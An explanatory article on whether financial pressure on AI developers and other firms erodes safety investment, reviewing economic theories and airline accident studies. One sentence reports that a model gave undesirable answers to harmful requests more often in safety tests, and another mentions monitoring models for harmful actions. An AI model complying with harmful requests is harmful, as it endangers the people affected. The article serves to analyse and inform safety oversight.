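# How financial pressure on AI developers could erode safety investment

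## What are financial pressure and safety investment?

Safety investment is the money, staff, computing power and time that a firm uses to lower the chance or severity of harm from its operations or products. It competes with everything else in the budget. Suppose a company has to save $10 million before the quarter ends. It cannot skip the interest on its loans, and closing a product line would immediately reduce sales. But it could delay an equipment overhaul, leave two safety engineering jobs unfilled or shorten the tests on a new product, and in most quarters nothing would go wrong. Since at least the 1970s, economists have studied whether firms under financial pressure have worse safety records, at first mainly by looking at airlines. The same question now applies to AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google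 DeepMind.

### Three kinds of financial pressure

A firm is under financial pressure if it is short of cash, has large fixed obligations (payments it must make regardless of sales), or has investors or lenders who demand better results. These conditions often, but not always, occur together. The balance sheets below are for three invented manufacturers.

| $ million | Cash-poor firm | Indebted firm | Owner-pressed firm |
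|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | 2 | 45 | 45 |
| Machinery and other assets | 98 | 55 | 55 |
| Total assets | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Debt | 10 | 70 | 10 |
| Owners' stake | 90 | 30 | 90 |
| Debt divided by assets | 10% | 70% | 10% |

The cash-poor firm owes little, but it has $2 million in the bank and a $5 million payroll due on Friday. A bank would normally lend against the machinery. If no bank will, the firm has a financing constraint, meaning it cannot raise money even for spending that would later pay for itself. It is also close to financial distress, in which a firm may be unable to pay what it owes.

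The indebted firm could meet that payroll nine times over. Its problem is leverage, the share of its financing that comes from debt, usually measured as debt divided by assets. It owes interest and repayments in good years and bad. Its loan contract may also contain a covenant, a condition that, if broken, gives the lender power over the borrower, such as the right to demand early repayment. If the covenant caps leverage at 75%, a loss of $7 million would break it, because the firm's $70 million of debt would be slightly more than 75% of its remaining $93 million of assets. Under limited liability, owners lose at most what they put into a firm, whatever harm it causes. If an accident did $200 million of damage, this firm's owners would lose only their $30 million stake.

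The firm under pressure from its owners makes an operating profit, before interest and tax, of $4 million on revenue of $50 million. Its operating margin is 8%, but its shareholders want 12%, so the managers have to find another $2 million a year in profit. This pressure doesn't appear on the balance sheet, which shows plenty of cash and little debt.

AI developers also have purchase commitments, which are contracts to pay for future goods or services, in this case computing power, sometimes whether or not the buyer uses them. Accountants usually leave these commitments off the balance sheet until the seller delivers, so a firm can look nearly free of debt and still have enormous fixed obligations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put Anthropic's funds on hand at $131 billion and its computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *Anthropic’s spending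 exposes AI’s profit problem*, noted that much of the revenue meant to cover those commitments comes without long-term contracts.

Young companies are also often described by their cash burn and annualized revenue. Cash burn is the amount by which a firm's cash spending exceeds its cash receipts in a period. A firm that has $45 million and burns $3 million a month will run out of cash in fifteen months. Annualized revenue is the revenue of a recent short period scaled up to a year. A company that took in $10 million in June has annualized revenue of $120 million, even if it took in only half that over the previous twelve months. The measure is informal, and it overstates a firm's yearly revenue if a good month does not last.

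Researchers measure financial pressure in different ways. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, relied mainly on the operating margins of American airlines. A low margin tends to lead to the three conditions but is not itself one of them. Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, used debt, cash and cash flow, each as a share of assets. Across their 2,251 firms, no two of these measures had a correlation above 0.3, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. Real firms therefore resemble the invented ones in this respect, and a result about debt may not hold for cash.

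### What the money buys

Rose describes safety investment at an airline as more frequent maintenance, more intensive training, more experienced crews, and newer aircraft with better safety technology. In factories, much of it is less tangible. Cohn and Wardlaw describe a speed limit of four miles an hour for forklifts at the aluminium maker Alcoa, and procedures that keep a faulty machine switched off until someone has repaired it properly. These measures need little equipment, but they slow work and leave machines idle, so the definition of safety investment should include time.

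AI developers' safety investment includes testing models before release for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Anthropic, for instance, tested its model Mythos 5 for exploit development, which means writing code that takes advantage of a software flaw. Such tests have become more laborious. According to the commentary *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, models now score so high on the formal tests that Anthropic also has to rely on expert probing and on uplift trials, which compare what people achieve with and without the model.

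Developers also pay people to try to break their safeguards, which is called red teaming. Staff, outside contractors or members of the public can do this work. Anthropic, for example, has run a bug bounty, which rewards outsiders for each weakness they find. Alignment researchers try to make models pursue the aims their developers intend, and to detect when they do not. Once a model is in use, developers monitor it for misuse and for harmful actions by the model itself. Security staff guard the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because a thief who copied them could run the model without safeguards.

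Much of this work must be repeated for each release, because a good result for one model does not guarantee a good result for its successor. When Anthropic ran its standard safety tests on Mythos 5.1, for example, the model gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent models had.

Safety spending includes more than salaries. OpenAI's newest monitoring system adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). The company also stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks while it strengthened its research systems, and kept its largest planned training run on hold. Such pauses cost far more than switching off the factory's machine. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, formally describes the trade-off a developer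 faces in dividing its computing power among making models more capable, safety research and serving customers. Any extra computing for safety then means either less to sell or slower progress.

Most of the large developers have set out some of their plans in a safety framework, a published policy on which dangerous capabilities the developer tests for and what safeguards it will require if it finds them. Anthropic (2026) calls its own framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, voluntary. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the original version tied levels of capability to required protections, and the company promised to pause development if it could not put those protections in place in time. Anthropic substantially rewrote the policy in February 2026, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) provides for a safety roadmap, risk reports and outside review. These frameworks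 describe planned work but don't show how much a developer spends.

### Why outsiders rarely see the spending

Firms seldom report how much they spend on safety, and many do not know. Cohn and Wardlaw found no systematic estimates of workplace safety spending because companies generally do not track it. They relied instead on anecdotes, such as an oil and gas driller's estimate that it spent $150 million on training and safety improvements between 2001 and 2010.

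Part of the difficulty is deciding what counts as safety investment. A newer aircraft is safer and also burns less fuel. Training a model to follow instructions faithfully makes a better product and may also prevent harm. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) calls for developers to log and disclose how they use their computing power, and it needed a separate supplement on where capabilities research ends and other research begins.

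AI developers publish little about how much they spend on safety. Epoch AI, a research group, divided three AI companies' spending into computing for research, other computing, staff and everything else, with no separate category for safety. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* estimates the safety share from what the companies publish, but warns that the connection between publications and effort is dubious. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, argues that developers should publish how they allocate computing power. The company considers this one of the easier inputs for outsiders to verify, as Wheatley (2026) reported in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*. Anthropic is the one company to have released a direct figure for safety, about 6% of its research and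 development computing over eight days in July, excluding salaries, which EconoTimes also reported in *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. Without a series of such figures, the public cannot tell whether the share is rising or falling.

The other obstacle is that successful safety work prevents accidents, and managers can't see the accidents it prevented. A hypothetical airline with 100,000 flights a year and three accidents per million flights, about the average rate that Rose reports for the early 1980s, should expect 0.3 accidents a year and has a 74% chance of a year with none. If it cut maintenance so badly that its risk doubled, the chance of a year without an accident would still be 55%. After such a year, its managers could sincerely conclude that the maintenance they cut had been a waste.

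### Three links

The worry about financial pressure combines two claims, that pressure reduces safety spending and that reduced spending causes harm. A researcher who cannot observe the spending can instead ask whether firms under pressure have more accidents. That question concerns a third link, directly from pressure to harm, which should be kept separate from the other two.

Most of the published studies measure only the direct link from financial pressure to harm. Rose explains that she could have modelled each step if she had good data on safety investment, but nobody could accurately quantify the airlines' maintenance, the quality of their staff and equipment, or their procedures. She therefore estimated what economists call a reduced form, which relates accidents to earlier finances and leaves out the steps in between.

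Financial pressure could lead to more accidents even if the safety budget stays intact. Experienced mechanics may leave a struggling airline, or managers may hurry the crews, and protecting the budget would do little to prevent the resulting accidents. A firm may also cut its safety spending and have no more accidents than before, because the work it dropped was useless or because a regulator enforces a minimum.

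For AI developers, the direct link is the hardest to study. Rose had up to thirty years of records for each of 35 airlines, but only a handful of companies train the most capable AI models, and they have done so for only a few years. The case that safety spending reduces harm rests largely on theory. In Gan's model, if full-speed development has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe, moving computing power from customers to safety research early on lowers that chance to 51%. The size of the drop depends on Gan's assumption about how well safety research works, which no one has measured.

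### How to read the studies

Even if firms with more debt have more injuries, debt may not be the cause. Cohn and Wardlaw list several other explanations. Heavy machinery is dangerous, and it is also good collateral, so firms that own a lot of it borrow more. Bad managers may lose money and neglect safety. A fast-growing firm uses up its cash and hires many inexperienced workers. Causation may also run the other way, since accidents are expensive. Other distortions can hide a real effect. For example, safety spending uses up money, so a careful firm can look poorer and have fewer injuries.

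Ideally, researchers would take two identical firms, give money to one at random, and compare injuries at both. Nobody can run that experiment, so they use substitutes. The simplest is to compare a firm's accidents this year with its finances last year, because the cost of this year's accidents can't have affected last year's finances.

Fixed effects, a statistical method, go further by comparing each firm or workplace with itself over time, which removes any lasting differences between them. Even if a mine is always more dangerous than a bakery, the method tests only whether the mine has more injuries than usual after its owner's debt rises. In Cohn and Wardlaw's data, workplaces had fewer injuries where the parent firm held more cash, but the pattern vanished once they compared each workplace with itself. Most of their workplaces appeared only once and so dropped out of that comparison.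 The method also cannot remove differences that change over time, such as the arrival of a bad manager.

A natural experiment is an outside event that changes some firms' finances and not others', so that researchers can compare the two groups. In 2004 a change in American law let companies bring home foreign profits at a tax rate of 5.25% instead of 35%. Firms with such profits received a windfall unrelated to how safe their plants were. Cohn and Wardlaw matched workplaces of these firms with similar workplaces at other firms and compared the changes in injuries. In an invented example, injuries per hundred workers fall from 4.0 to 3.6 at the firms with the windfall and from 4.0 to 3.9 at the others. The estimated effect of the windfall is the difference between the two falls, 0.3 injuries per hundred workers. This assumes that injuries would have changed by the same amount in both groups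 without the windfall.

Chance also affects every such estimate, especially when accidents are rare. The standard error measures how much an estimate would typically vary by chance alone. As a rule of thumb, values within two standard errors of the estimate fit the data reasonably well, and if zero lies outside that range, researchers call the result statistically significant at the 5% level. Rose's basic estimate for operating margin was −0.969, with a standard error of 0.537. On that estimate, each extra percentage point of margin went with an accident rate about 1% lower. The range runs from about −2.0 to +0.1, so it includes an effect twice as large as the estimate and, narrowly, no effect. The same reasoning applies to studies that find no effect. Earlier work on airlines had detected little connection between finances and accidents, but Rose points out that a connection would have been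 hard to detect with so few accidents and such small samples.

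## Why might a firm short of money spend less on safety?

A connection between debt and injuries is more believable if a theory explains it. Economists have proposed several theories, mostly to explain why firms under financial pressure invest less in general. The theories differ on which firms would cut back, and some imply that pressure makes firms more careful. Nearly all of them explain how pressure affects spending and assume that spending reduces harm.

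### Expensive outside money

In a textbook capital market, a firm with a worthwhile project can always raise the money for it, so the cash it already has should not affect whether it invests. *Financing Constraints and Corporate Investment* (Fazzari, Hubbard and Petersen, 1988) explains why real markets work less well. Firms pay fees to sell shares, and in the early 1970s these took about 14% of the proceeds of the smallest issues. American taxes had also long favoured profits a firm kept over profits it paid out. The paper's main explanation is that outsiders know less about a firm than its managers do.

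Suppose half the firms in an industry are worth $100 million and half are worth $50 million. Investors can't tell them apart, so they value each at $75 million. One of the better firms wants to sell shares to pay for a $10 million overhaul, which would save it $12 million in losses from breakdowns and accidents. Investors expect an average firm to be worth $87 million after the overhaul, so they ask for about 11.5% of the shares for their $10 million. But this firm would be worth $112 million, which makes that stake worth $12.9 million, more than the overhaul saves. The existing owners would end up slightly poorer, so they skip the overhaul. If the firm had a spare $10 million in the bank, they would have paid for the overhaul and gained $2 million.

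Banks have a similar problem. If a bank raises its interest rate, the safest borrowers drop out first, so the bank may prefer to turn some applicants away, whatever interest rate they would accept.

To test whether this matters, Fazzari and colleagues followed 422 growing American manufacturers from 1970 to 1984 and grouped them by the dividends they paid. A firm that pays large dividends can cut them in a bad year, but a firm that already keeps nearly all its profits can't free up much money that way. Among the 49 firms with the lowest dividends, an extra dollar of cash flow was associated with 46 cents more investment in plant and equipment, compared with 23 cents among the firms with the highest. The gap was wider from 1970 to 1975, when investors knew less about the low-dividend firms, at 67 cents against 25. Cash flow may also signal good business prospects, which would raise investment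 at any firm, so the gap between the groups is better evidence than either figure alone.

These results concern machines and buildings, but Cohn and Wardlaw argue that safety spending is especially easy to cut because its benefits arrive slowly and are hard to demonstrate to investors. A training course also can't serve as collateral for a loan, as a machine can. If the theory is right, safety should suffer when a firm runs low on cash and recover when it gets more, whatever the source.

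### Debt overhang

A firm may also neglect safety when its owners could easily find the money, because most of the benefit would go to its lenders. Suppose a firm owes $70 million but its business is now worth only $60 million. A $5 million safety overhaul would raise that value to $72 million. If the owners pay for it, the first $10 million of the gain goes to the lenders, and the owners get back only $2 million of their $5 million. They would refuse, even though the overhaul adds more than twice its cost to the firm's value. If the firm had no debt, the owners would receive the whole $12 million and would agree to pay.

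Economists call this debt overhang. Myers (1976), in *Determinants of Corporate Borrowing*, showed that it can arise even in a perfect capital market. In the simplest version of the model, a firm without debt invests whenever the result is worth more than the outlay, but a firm with debt invests only if the result also exceeds the outlay plus the promised debt payment. Myers counted equipment maintenance and employee training among the outlays that owners might skip.

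Lenders would like a contract that obliges the firm to make every worthwhile investment. Myers thought this practically impossible, because managers estimate what an investment is worth and can always give a low estimate. The problem disappears if the debt falls due before the investment decision, because the lenders then take over the firm and pay for the overhaul themselves.

A gift of cash would help a firm with a financing constraint, but it might not help one with debt overhang, because the owners would rather pay themselves a dividend if their loan contracts allowed it. Debt should also matter only if there is a real chance that the firm will not repay it in full, so a firm with large but safe debts has no overhang.

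### Gambling with the lenders' money

When a firm is close to insolvency, its owners may even prefer the more dangerous course. This is called risk-shifting, an idea usually traced to Michael Jensen and William Meckling's 1976 work on conflicts between owners, managers and lenders. According to Fazzari and colleagues, the more a firm has borrowed relative to its owners' stake, the more the owners' interests diverge from the lenders'. Managers who act for the owners may then accept projects that lose money on average.

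Suppose a firm owes $70 million, due in a year. With proper maintenance, its business will be worth $71 million when the debt is due, and the owners will keep $1 million. Skipping the maintenance saves $5 million but creates a 10% chance of an accident that leaves only $20 million. The owners would then have a 90% chance of $6 million and a 10% chance of nothing, an average of $5.4 million. The lenders would receive an average of $65 million instead of $70 million. Skipping maintenance therefore lowers the firm's expected value by $0.6 million but raises the owners' expected share by $4.4 million.

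If the same firm owed only $10 million, its owners would bear the whole cost of the accident. They would expect $61 million with maintenance and $60.4 million without it, so they would keep maintaining. Heavy debt therefore weakens the owners' incentive to spend on safety when the firm is near insolvency, because they have little left to lose.

In *Competition on the Basis of Safety?*, Savage describes an airline that is short of money. It can save on prevention now and, if a plane crashes later, leave the bankruptcy court to deal with the cost. Savage also gives a less callous version, in which the managers hope the savings will keep the airline alive until business improves. An outsider would struggle to tell the two apart, because both airlines cut the same spending. Either plan works only if the cuts don't break a loan covenant that would let the lenders step in.

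### Harm larger than the firm

Accidents often injure people who, unlike lenders, didn't choose to do business with the firm, and limited liability can leave them without compensation. A firm is judgment-proof if it can't pay all the damages a court might order. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analysed how this affects the care a firm takes.

Suppose an accident would do $2,000 million of harm and the firm is under strict liability, which means it must pay for any accident it causes, however careful it was. If the firm spends *s* million dollars on safety, the probability of an accident is 0.10·exp(−*s*/20). With no spending the risk is 10%, and each additional $14 million (about) halves it.

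Owners who stand to lose the full $2,000 million add what they spend to what they expect to pay in damages, and choose the *s* that makes this total as small as possible:

*s* + 2,000 × 0.10·exp(−*s*/20) = *s* + 200·exp(−*s*/20)

The total is smallest when one more dollar spent on safety reduces expected damages by one dollar. That happens when 10·exp(−*s*/20) = 1, so *s* is 20 times the natural logarithm of 10, or about 46. The owners therefore spend about $46 million on safety, which leaves a 1% risk.

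If the owners have only $500 million to lose, they minimise *s* + 50·exp(−*s*/20) instead. They spend about $18 million and leave a 4% risk. If they have only $200 million to lose, the first $1 million of safety spending would lower the risk by about half a percentage point, which is worth slightly less than $1 million to them, so they spend nothing and the risk stays at 10%.

| Owners' stake ($ million) | Safety spending | Accident risk | Spending plus owners' expected loss | Spending plus total expected harm |
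|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 46 | 1% | 66 | 66 |
| 500 | 18 | 4% | 38 | 98 |
| 200 | 0 | 10% | 20 | 200 |

Owners' costs are lowest when they are poorest, but the combined cost to everyone is then highest. None of these firms needs to be in debt or short of cash. In this theory, financial pressure matters only when losses leave the owners' stake smaller than the possible harm. A firm whose value fell from $20 billion to $5 billion would still spend $46 million on safety. Having less at stake than the harm they could cause can also lead owners into businesses they should avoid. Shavell gives the example of an electric utility with $100 million of assets that builds a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses.

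A firm's incentive to spend on safety also depends on the legal rule. Under a negligence rule, a firm pays only if it took less care than the law required. If courts required the $46 million, any firm with more than about $740 million at stake would spend it, because that would remove its liability. The two poorer firms in the table would still find it cheaper to be negligent.

Insurance is an imperfect remedy because the people and firms with the fewest assets have the least reason to buy it voluntarily. Shavell considers someone with $30,000 who could cause $100,000 of harm. If that person bought full cover, 70% of the premium would pay for damages they would not have paid without insurance.

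### Running down a reputation

Customers could punish a careless firm even if the courts did not. In 1981 Benjamin Klein and Keith Leffler argued that buyers can keep a firm honest by paying it more than good quality costs to produce. The firm loses this premium once customers find out that it has cheated. Rasmusen and Perri (2001) objected in *Can High Prices Ensure Product Quality* that the argument relies on buyers knowing the firm's costs, which they rarely do.

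Suppose customers pay a firm a premium of $10 million a year for quality, and the firm could save $30 million by cutting quality before anyone noticed. At an interest rate of 10%, a permanent $10 million a year is worth $100 million today, so the firm does better by maintaining quality. If it also has a 30% chance of failing each year, the expected premiums are worth only $17.5 million, so it does better by cutting quality.

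Maksimovic and Titman (1991), in *Financial Policy and Reputation for Product Quality*, connected this argument to debt. Phillips and Sertsios (2011), in *How Do Firm Financial Conditions Affect Product Quality and Pricing?*, applied the 1991 model to airlines. Passengers learn how good a flight is only after they have paid for it, so an airline that cuts quality has more cash for a while. Phillips and Sertsios compare this to an involuntary loan from consumers. The airline may survive until business picks up and then rebuild its reputation, but if it fails anyway, its lenders bear the loss of future customers.

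Their version of the theory also implies that quality should recover once a firm is formally bankrupt. Under Chapter 11, the American procedure for reorganising a bankrupt company, most payments to creditors stop. The managers hope to run the reorganised firm, and the creditors may soon own it, so both have reason to win customers back.

Maksimovic and Titman found an exception. Debt may make a firm's promise of quality more believable if its assets would sell for a high price when it closed. One likely reason is that the owners of a debt-free firm could cheat customers, close the business and keep the money from selling the assets, whereas at an indebted firm the lenders have first claim on that money.

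Theories of reputation are difficult to apply to safety. Moses and Savage (1990), in *Aviation Deregulation and Safety*, point out that passengers can't observe an airline's safety directly and that crashes are too rare and random for passengers to learn much from them. They see this as a reason for government inspection. According to Savage, one American study found that an airline lost only about 10–15% of one month's demand after a crash, though some airlines with notorious records had to shrink or close.

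Financial pressure can weaken a firm's reputational reason to be careful only if customers eventually find out about its faults. The effect should be largest for faults that customers discover after a delay, such as lost baggage, and smaller for disasters that may not happen for decades.

### Why pressure could make a firm more careful

Michael Jensen argued in 1986 that debt disciplines managers, because interest payments take up spare cash they might otherwise waste and force them to run the business efficiently. Cohn and Wardlaw note that such efficiency could also reduce injuries. This is plausible where accidents come from disorder, such as badly planned work or neglected machines. It is less plausible where safety depends on precautions that slow production, since a manager looking for waste might cut them. If the argument holds, debt should reduce injuries most at badly run firms with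 plenty of spare cash.

Fear of failure could have a similar effect. Suppose two firms each expect future profits worth $300 million, which they would lose if they closed. One has $500 million in cash and the other has $50 million. An accident that does $100 million of damage costs the rich firm's owners $100 million. The poor firm can't pay and has to close, so its owners lose $350 million and have much more reason to prevent the accident. But if the damage is $2 billion, both firms close, and the rich firm's owners lose $800 million while the poor firm's owners still lose $350 million. Poor firms with good prospects should therefore take more care than rich ones to avoid moderate accidents, but less care to avoid catastrophes.

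Beard (1990), in *Bankruptcy and Care Choice*, identified another reason a nearly insolvent firm might take more care. Shavell's model treats care as effort, like a driver's attention, which uses up none of the firm's assets. But a firm that buys safety equipment has less money left for accident victims or other creditors to take. Miceli and Segerson (2002), in *A Note on Optimal Care by Wealth-Constrained Injurers*, explain that if an accident with probability *p* would take everything the owners have, a dollar spent on safety costs them only 1 − *p* dollars on average, because they might have lost it anyway. Beard showed that this discount can lead a firm to take too much care as well as too little.

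The discount hardly matters in the worked example. With it, the firm with $200 million spends $1.7 million instead of nothing, and the firm with $500 million spends only about $0.1 million more. Firms spend more than the ideal $46 million only if their owners' stake is between about $2,026 million and $2,046 million, and the excess is at most $0.2 million. The effect is small because the accident probability never exceeds 10%, so a dollar of safety always costs at least 90 cents. It would be large only for a firm that was quite likely to have a ruinous accident.

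Dari Mattiacci and de Geest, in *When Will Judgment Proof Injurers Take Too Much Precaution?*, found that firms at risk of insolvency may overspend on measures that make an accident less likely, but not on measures that only make it less severe. For example, if even a small fire would bankrupt a firm, its owners gain nothing financially from sprinklers that only stop the fire from spreading.

### Missing a profit target

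Most of these theories assume that managers weigh probabilities on the owners' behalf. The behavioural theory of the firm, which Richard Cyert and James March published in 1963, assumes only that managers compare profit with a target, usually based on the firm's past results or its rivals'. They look for a quick remedy when profit falls short, and otherwise mostly leave things alone.

The previous section described a manufacturer whose shareholders wanted a 12% operating margin. Its revenue was $50 million. At a margin of 11.8%, its managers would be $0.1 million short, and postponing one overhaul could close the gap. At 2%, they would be $5 million short, far more than they could save by trimming maintenance, so they might sell a division instead. On this reasoning, the temptation to cut safety is greatest just below the target, and even a firm with plenty of cash and no debt can give in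 to it. Peter Madsen later tested this theory on airlines. Competition can also create targets other than profit, as when AI developers race to release the next model.

A firm short of money can cut safety spending without anyone deciding that safety is worth less than before. Cohn and Wardlaw mention that a plant may do so to stay within its annual budget. Savage recounts an argument by the writer John Nance about American airlines after 1978, when the government stopped controlling fares and routes. In Nance's account, maintenance executives found it hard to resist demands for savings because nobody could say how much risk a particular cut would add.

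### Predictions to compare with the evidence

| Theory | Effect of pressure on safety spending | Where it should be strongest | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financing constraint | Lower | Firms with little cash and no willing lender | A cash windfall leaves safety unchanged |
| Debt overhang | Lower | Firms that may not repay their debt in full | Debt matters just as much at firms sure to repay |
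| Risk-shifting | Lower | Firms on the edge of insolvency | Safety does not worsen as default approaches |
| Judgment-proof problem | Lower | Firms that could do more harm than their owners can pay for | Such firms take as much care as richer ones |
| Running down a reputation | Lower | Firms that may fail before customers notice | Quality holds up in distress, or falls further in Chapter 11 |
| Debt discipline | Higher | Cash-rich, badly run firms | Injuries at such firms rise with debt |
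| Fear of failure | Higher | Weak firms with good prospects, for moderate accidents | Such firms take less care than strong ones |
| Safety paid from assets at risk | Slightly higher | Firms quite likely to have a ruinous accident | Such firms cut costly precautions as readily as free ones |
| Profit targets | Lower | Firms just short of a target, even rich ones | Missing a target makes no difference at solvent firms |

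## Do less profitable airlines have more accidents?

At small and medium-sized American airlines, accidents probably became more likely after less profitable years, at least from the late 1950s to the mid-1980s. For large airlines and for recent decades, the studies contradict each other. Airlines still offer some of the best data on how profitability affects safety. Even privately held American airlines must disclose their financial results, and the federal National Transportation Safety Board keeps detailed records of accidents, according to the BYU News article *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines’ profitability and their accident rates*.

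### American airlines from 1957 to 1986

Rose's 1990 study covers 35 large passenger airlines over thirty years. Some of them entered or left the industry during that time, so the data consist of 726 carrier-years (one airline in one year). An event counts as an accident if someone dies or is seriously injured, or if the aircraft is substantially damaged. The airlines averaged 1.35 accidents per carrier-year, or roughly 980 in all, about 120 of them fatal.

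An ordinary regression can predict a negative number of accidents, so it suits such data badly. Rose used a Poisson model, which treats accidents as rare events that may happen on any flight:

expected accidents = departures × exp(*Xβ*)

Departures are in thousands. *X* is the airline's characteristics that year, and *β* is the weights that best fit the data. The exponential function turns the weighted sum of the characteristics, *Xβ*, into an accident rate that can't be negative. The characteristic of interest is the previous year's operating margin. The others are the average length of a flight, the airline's accumulated experience, its share of international flights and whether it was based in Alaska. The model also adjusts for each calendar year, to allow for better technology and anything else that affected all airlines.

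Given the weight of −0.969, an operating margin one standard deviation (7.6 percentage points) higher went with 7.4% fewer accidents. At the accident rates of 1981–86, that is a fall from 3.42 to 3.17 per million flights. An airline with 150,000 flights a year would expect 0.48 accidents a year instead of 0.51, or one fewer every 27 years, which is too small a difference for anyone working there to notice. Flying in Alaska mattered far more. Airlines there had about three and a half times as many accidents per flight as comparable airlines elsewhere.

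Rose also used fixed effects to account for lasting differences between airlines, such as the quality of their management. This made the estimated link between profit and safety stronger and more precise.

### Size and reporting

Rose also estimated the effect separately for small, medium and large airlines. In the table, −2.78 means that the rate was about 2.8% lower for each extra percentage point of margin. Standard errors are in brackets.

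| Airlines | Departures a year | Accidents, basic model | Accidents, fixed effects | Incidents, fixed effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Under 75,000 | −2.28 (1.88) | −2.78 (0.94) | −4.19 (0.46) |
| Medium | 75,000 to 225,000 | −0.85 (0.81) | −1.80 (0.64) | −2.72 (0.16) |
| Large | Over 225,000 | +0.02 (0.99) | −0.69 (0.58) | +0.73 (0.14) |

The link between profitability and accidents looks strongest at small airlines and is indistinguishable from zero at large ones. But the estimates are so imprecise that, in the basic model, Rose could not rule out that the effect is the same at airlines of every size.

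Incidents are hazardous events that stop short of an accident, such as a near collision in the air. They are far more common than accidents, at 87 per million flights in the early 1980s, so Rose could measure their relationship with profit more precisely. That relationship clearly differed among the three groups. Small and medium airlines reported fewer incidents when their margins rose, but large airlines reported more.

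Incidents are only counted if someone reports them. In Rose's model, international flights had only 1–5% as many incidents as similar domestic ones, probably because many went unreported. If struggling airlines also report less, they will look safer than they are. This bias can't explain the results for small and medium airlines, because it would push them in the opposite direction, but it could explain the result for large airlines if the more profitable ones were more diligent about reporting.

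Rose suggested several reasons why profit might matter less at a large airline. A large airline may raise money more easily, and the public knows more about its safety record. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American airlines, may also watch it more closely. Rose lacked reliable financial data on commuter airlines, so even the small airlines in the study were among the bigger ones in the industry. The results therefore don't cover operators as small as Chalk's Ocean Airways, whose poorly maintained seaplane crashed off Miami in 2005.

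The results for low profits also don't hold consistently for other kinds of financial pressure. Rose tried two more measures on the incident data: working capital, which is short-term assets minus short-term debts, and interest coverage, which compares earnings with interest payments. At medium airlines, stronger finances went with fewer incidents on every measure. But small airlines with more working capital or better interest coverage reported more incidents than other small airlines with the same margin. Rose found this hard to interpret, and it doesn't fit well with the theory that airlines neglect safety because they run out of cash.

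### Rare events and small samples

In 1986 Devra Golbe found no significant link between profit and accidents, though the estimate was in the direction of more accidents at profitable airlines. Golbe compared 11 major airlines over two four-year periods in the 1960s, according to *Fear of Flying?* (Rose 1991), a survey of this research.

A sample that small could easily miss an effect as large as Rose's. If two groups of airlines fly equally often but their margins differ by 15 percentage points, Rose's basic estimate implies that the more profitable group should have about 14% fewer accidents. Each group would need about 370 accidents for that difference to be twice its standard error. At three accidents per million flights, the two groups would have to make almost 250 million flights in total. Fatal accidents are rarer, so studies limited to them are even less likely to produce a clear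 result.

In 1989, William Evans obtained almost the same estimate as Rose, using data on about 100 airlines from 1970 to 1987. But he related accidents to profit in the same year, and an accident can reduce that year's profit.

Studies that use industry-wide totals have mostly found little link between airlines' finances and accidents. Bahram Adrangi and colleagues tested several financial variables on data from 1938 to 1994, and none helped to predict accidents. *Safety, profitability and the load factor for airlines in the USA* reports no effect of profitability alone, but some evidence of an effect when the test also includes growth in the load factor, the share of seats filled. Industry totals hide differences between airlines, so they are a weak test of whether less profitable airlines are less safe.

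### Debt, bond ratings and maintenance

*Revisiting the relationship between profitability and air carrier safety* (Raghavan and Rhoades, 2005) extended the American data to 2002 and again found more accidents at less profitable airlines. The link was statistically significant only among regional airlines, according to *Analyzing aviation safety* (Oster, Strong and Zorn, 2013). This supports Rose's finding about size, but not independently, because most of the years overlap.

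Profit is also a questionable measure of financial health, since skimping on maintenance makes an airline more profitable until something breaks. In *Financial health and airline safety*, Noronha and Singal (2004) instead used bond ratings, which grade how likely a borrower is to repay. They found that American airlines with better ratings had fewer mishaps between 1983 and 1998. Phillips and Sertsios object that this only compares airlines with one another. Good management may explain both the better ratings and the fewer mishaps, and ratings change too slowly to show what happens when one airline's finances deteriorate.

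Dionne, Gagné and colleagues (1997), in *Debt, moral hazard and airline safety*, examined debt at Canadian airlines between 1976 and 1987, with mixed results. Reviewers disagree about whether the profitable airlines in this sample were safer. More clearly, small airlines that spent more on maintenance had fewer accidents, which is evidence that lower safety spending leads to more harm.

Wang, Hofer and Dresner (2013), in *Financial condition, safety investment and accident propensity in the US airline industry*, tried to measure the links between airlines' finances, safety investment and accidents together. They treated safety investment as a step between finances and accidents, and allowed for accidents leading an airline to invest more. Airlines that invested more in safety had fewer accidents, and accidents prompted more investment. But an airline's financial condition appeared to affect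 neither its investment nor its accidents.

This is the most direct evidence against the idea that airlines under pressure cut safety spending. Its weak point is its measure of financial condition, Altman's Z-score, which combines several accounting ratios to predict bankruptcy. Phillips and Sertsios argue that the growth of aircraft leasing has made such ratios unreliable for airlines. In their data, a measure based on share prices predicted bankruptcies far better than the Z-score. Wang and colleagues may have missed an effect because they could not accurately tell which airlines were in trouble.

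### Fuel prices

An airline's profits depend partly on its own decisions, but it can't control the price of fuel, which makes up 20–30% of its operating costs. *Economic Pressures on Airlines' Safety Performance* (Stamolampros, 2022) compared fuel prices with the monthly number of accidents and serious incidents at American airlines from 1990 to 2014. There were usually about five a month. If fuel prices rose by 10% in one month, the number three months later was 8–9% higher, or roughly one extra event every two months. The number also rose after increases in interest rates and stock market volatility.

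To find out why, Stamolampros looked at workplace safety violations at airlines. Inspectors found more violations per inspection after fuel prices and interest rates rose, and months with more violations also had more accidents. Employee satisfaction, measured by online reviews, was not significantly linked to accidents. Stamolampros concluded that managers' decisions were a more likely cause than employee stress.

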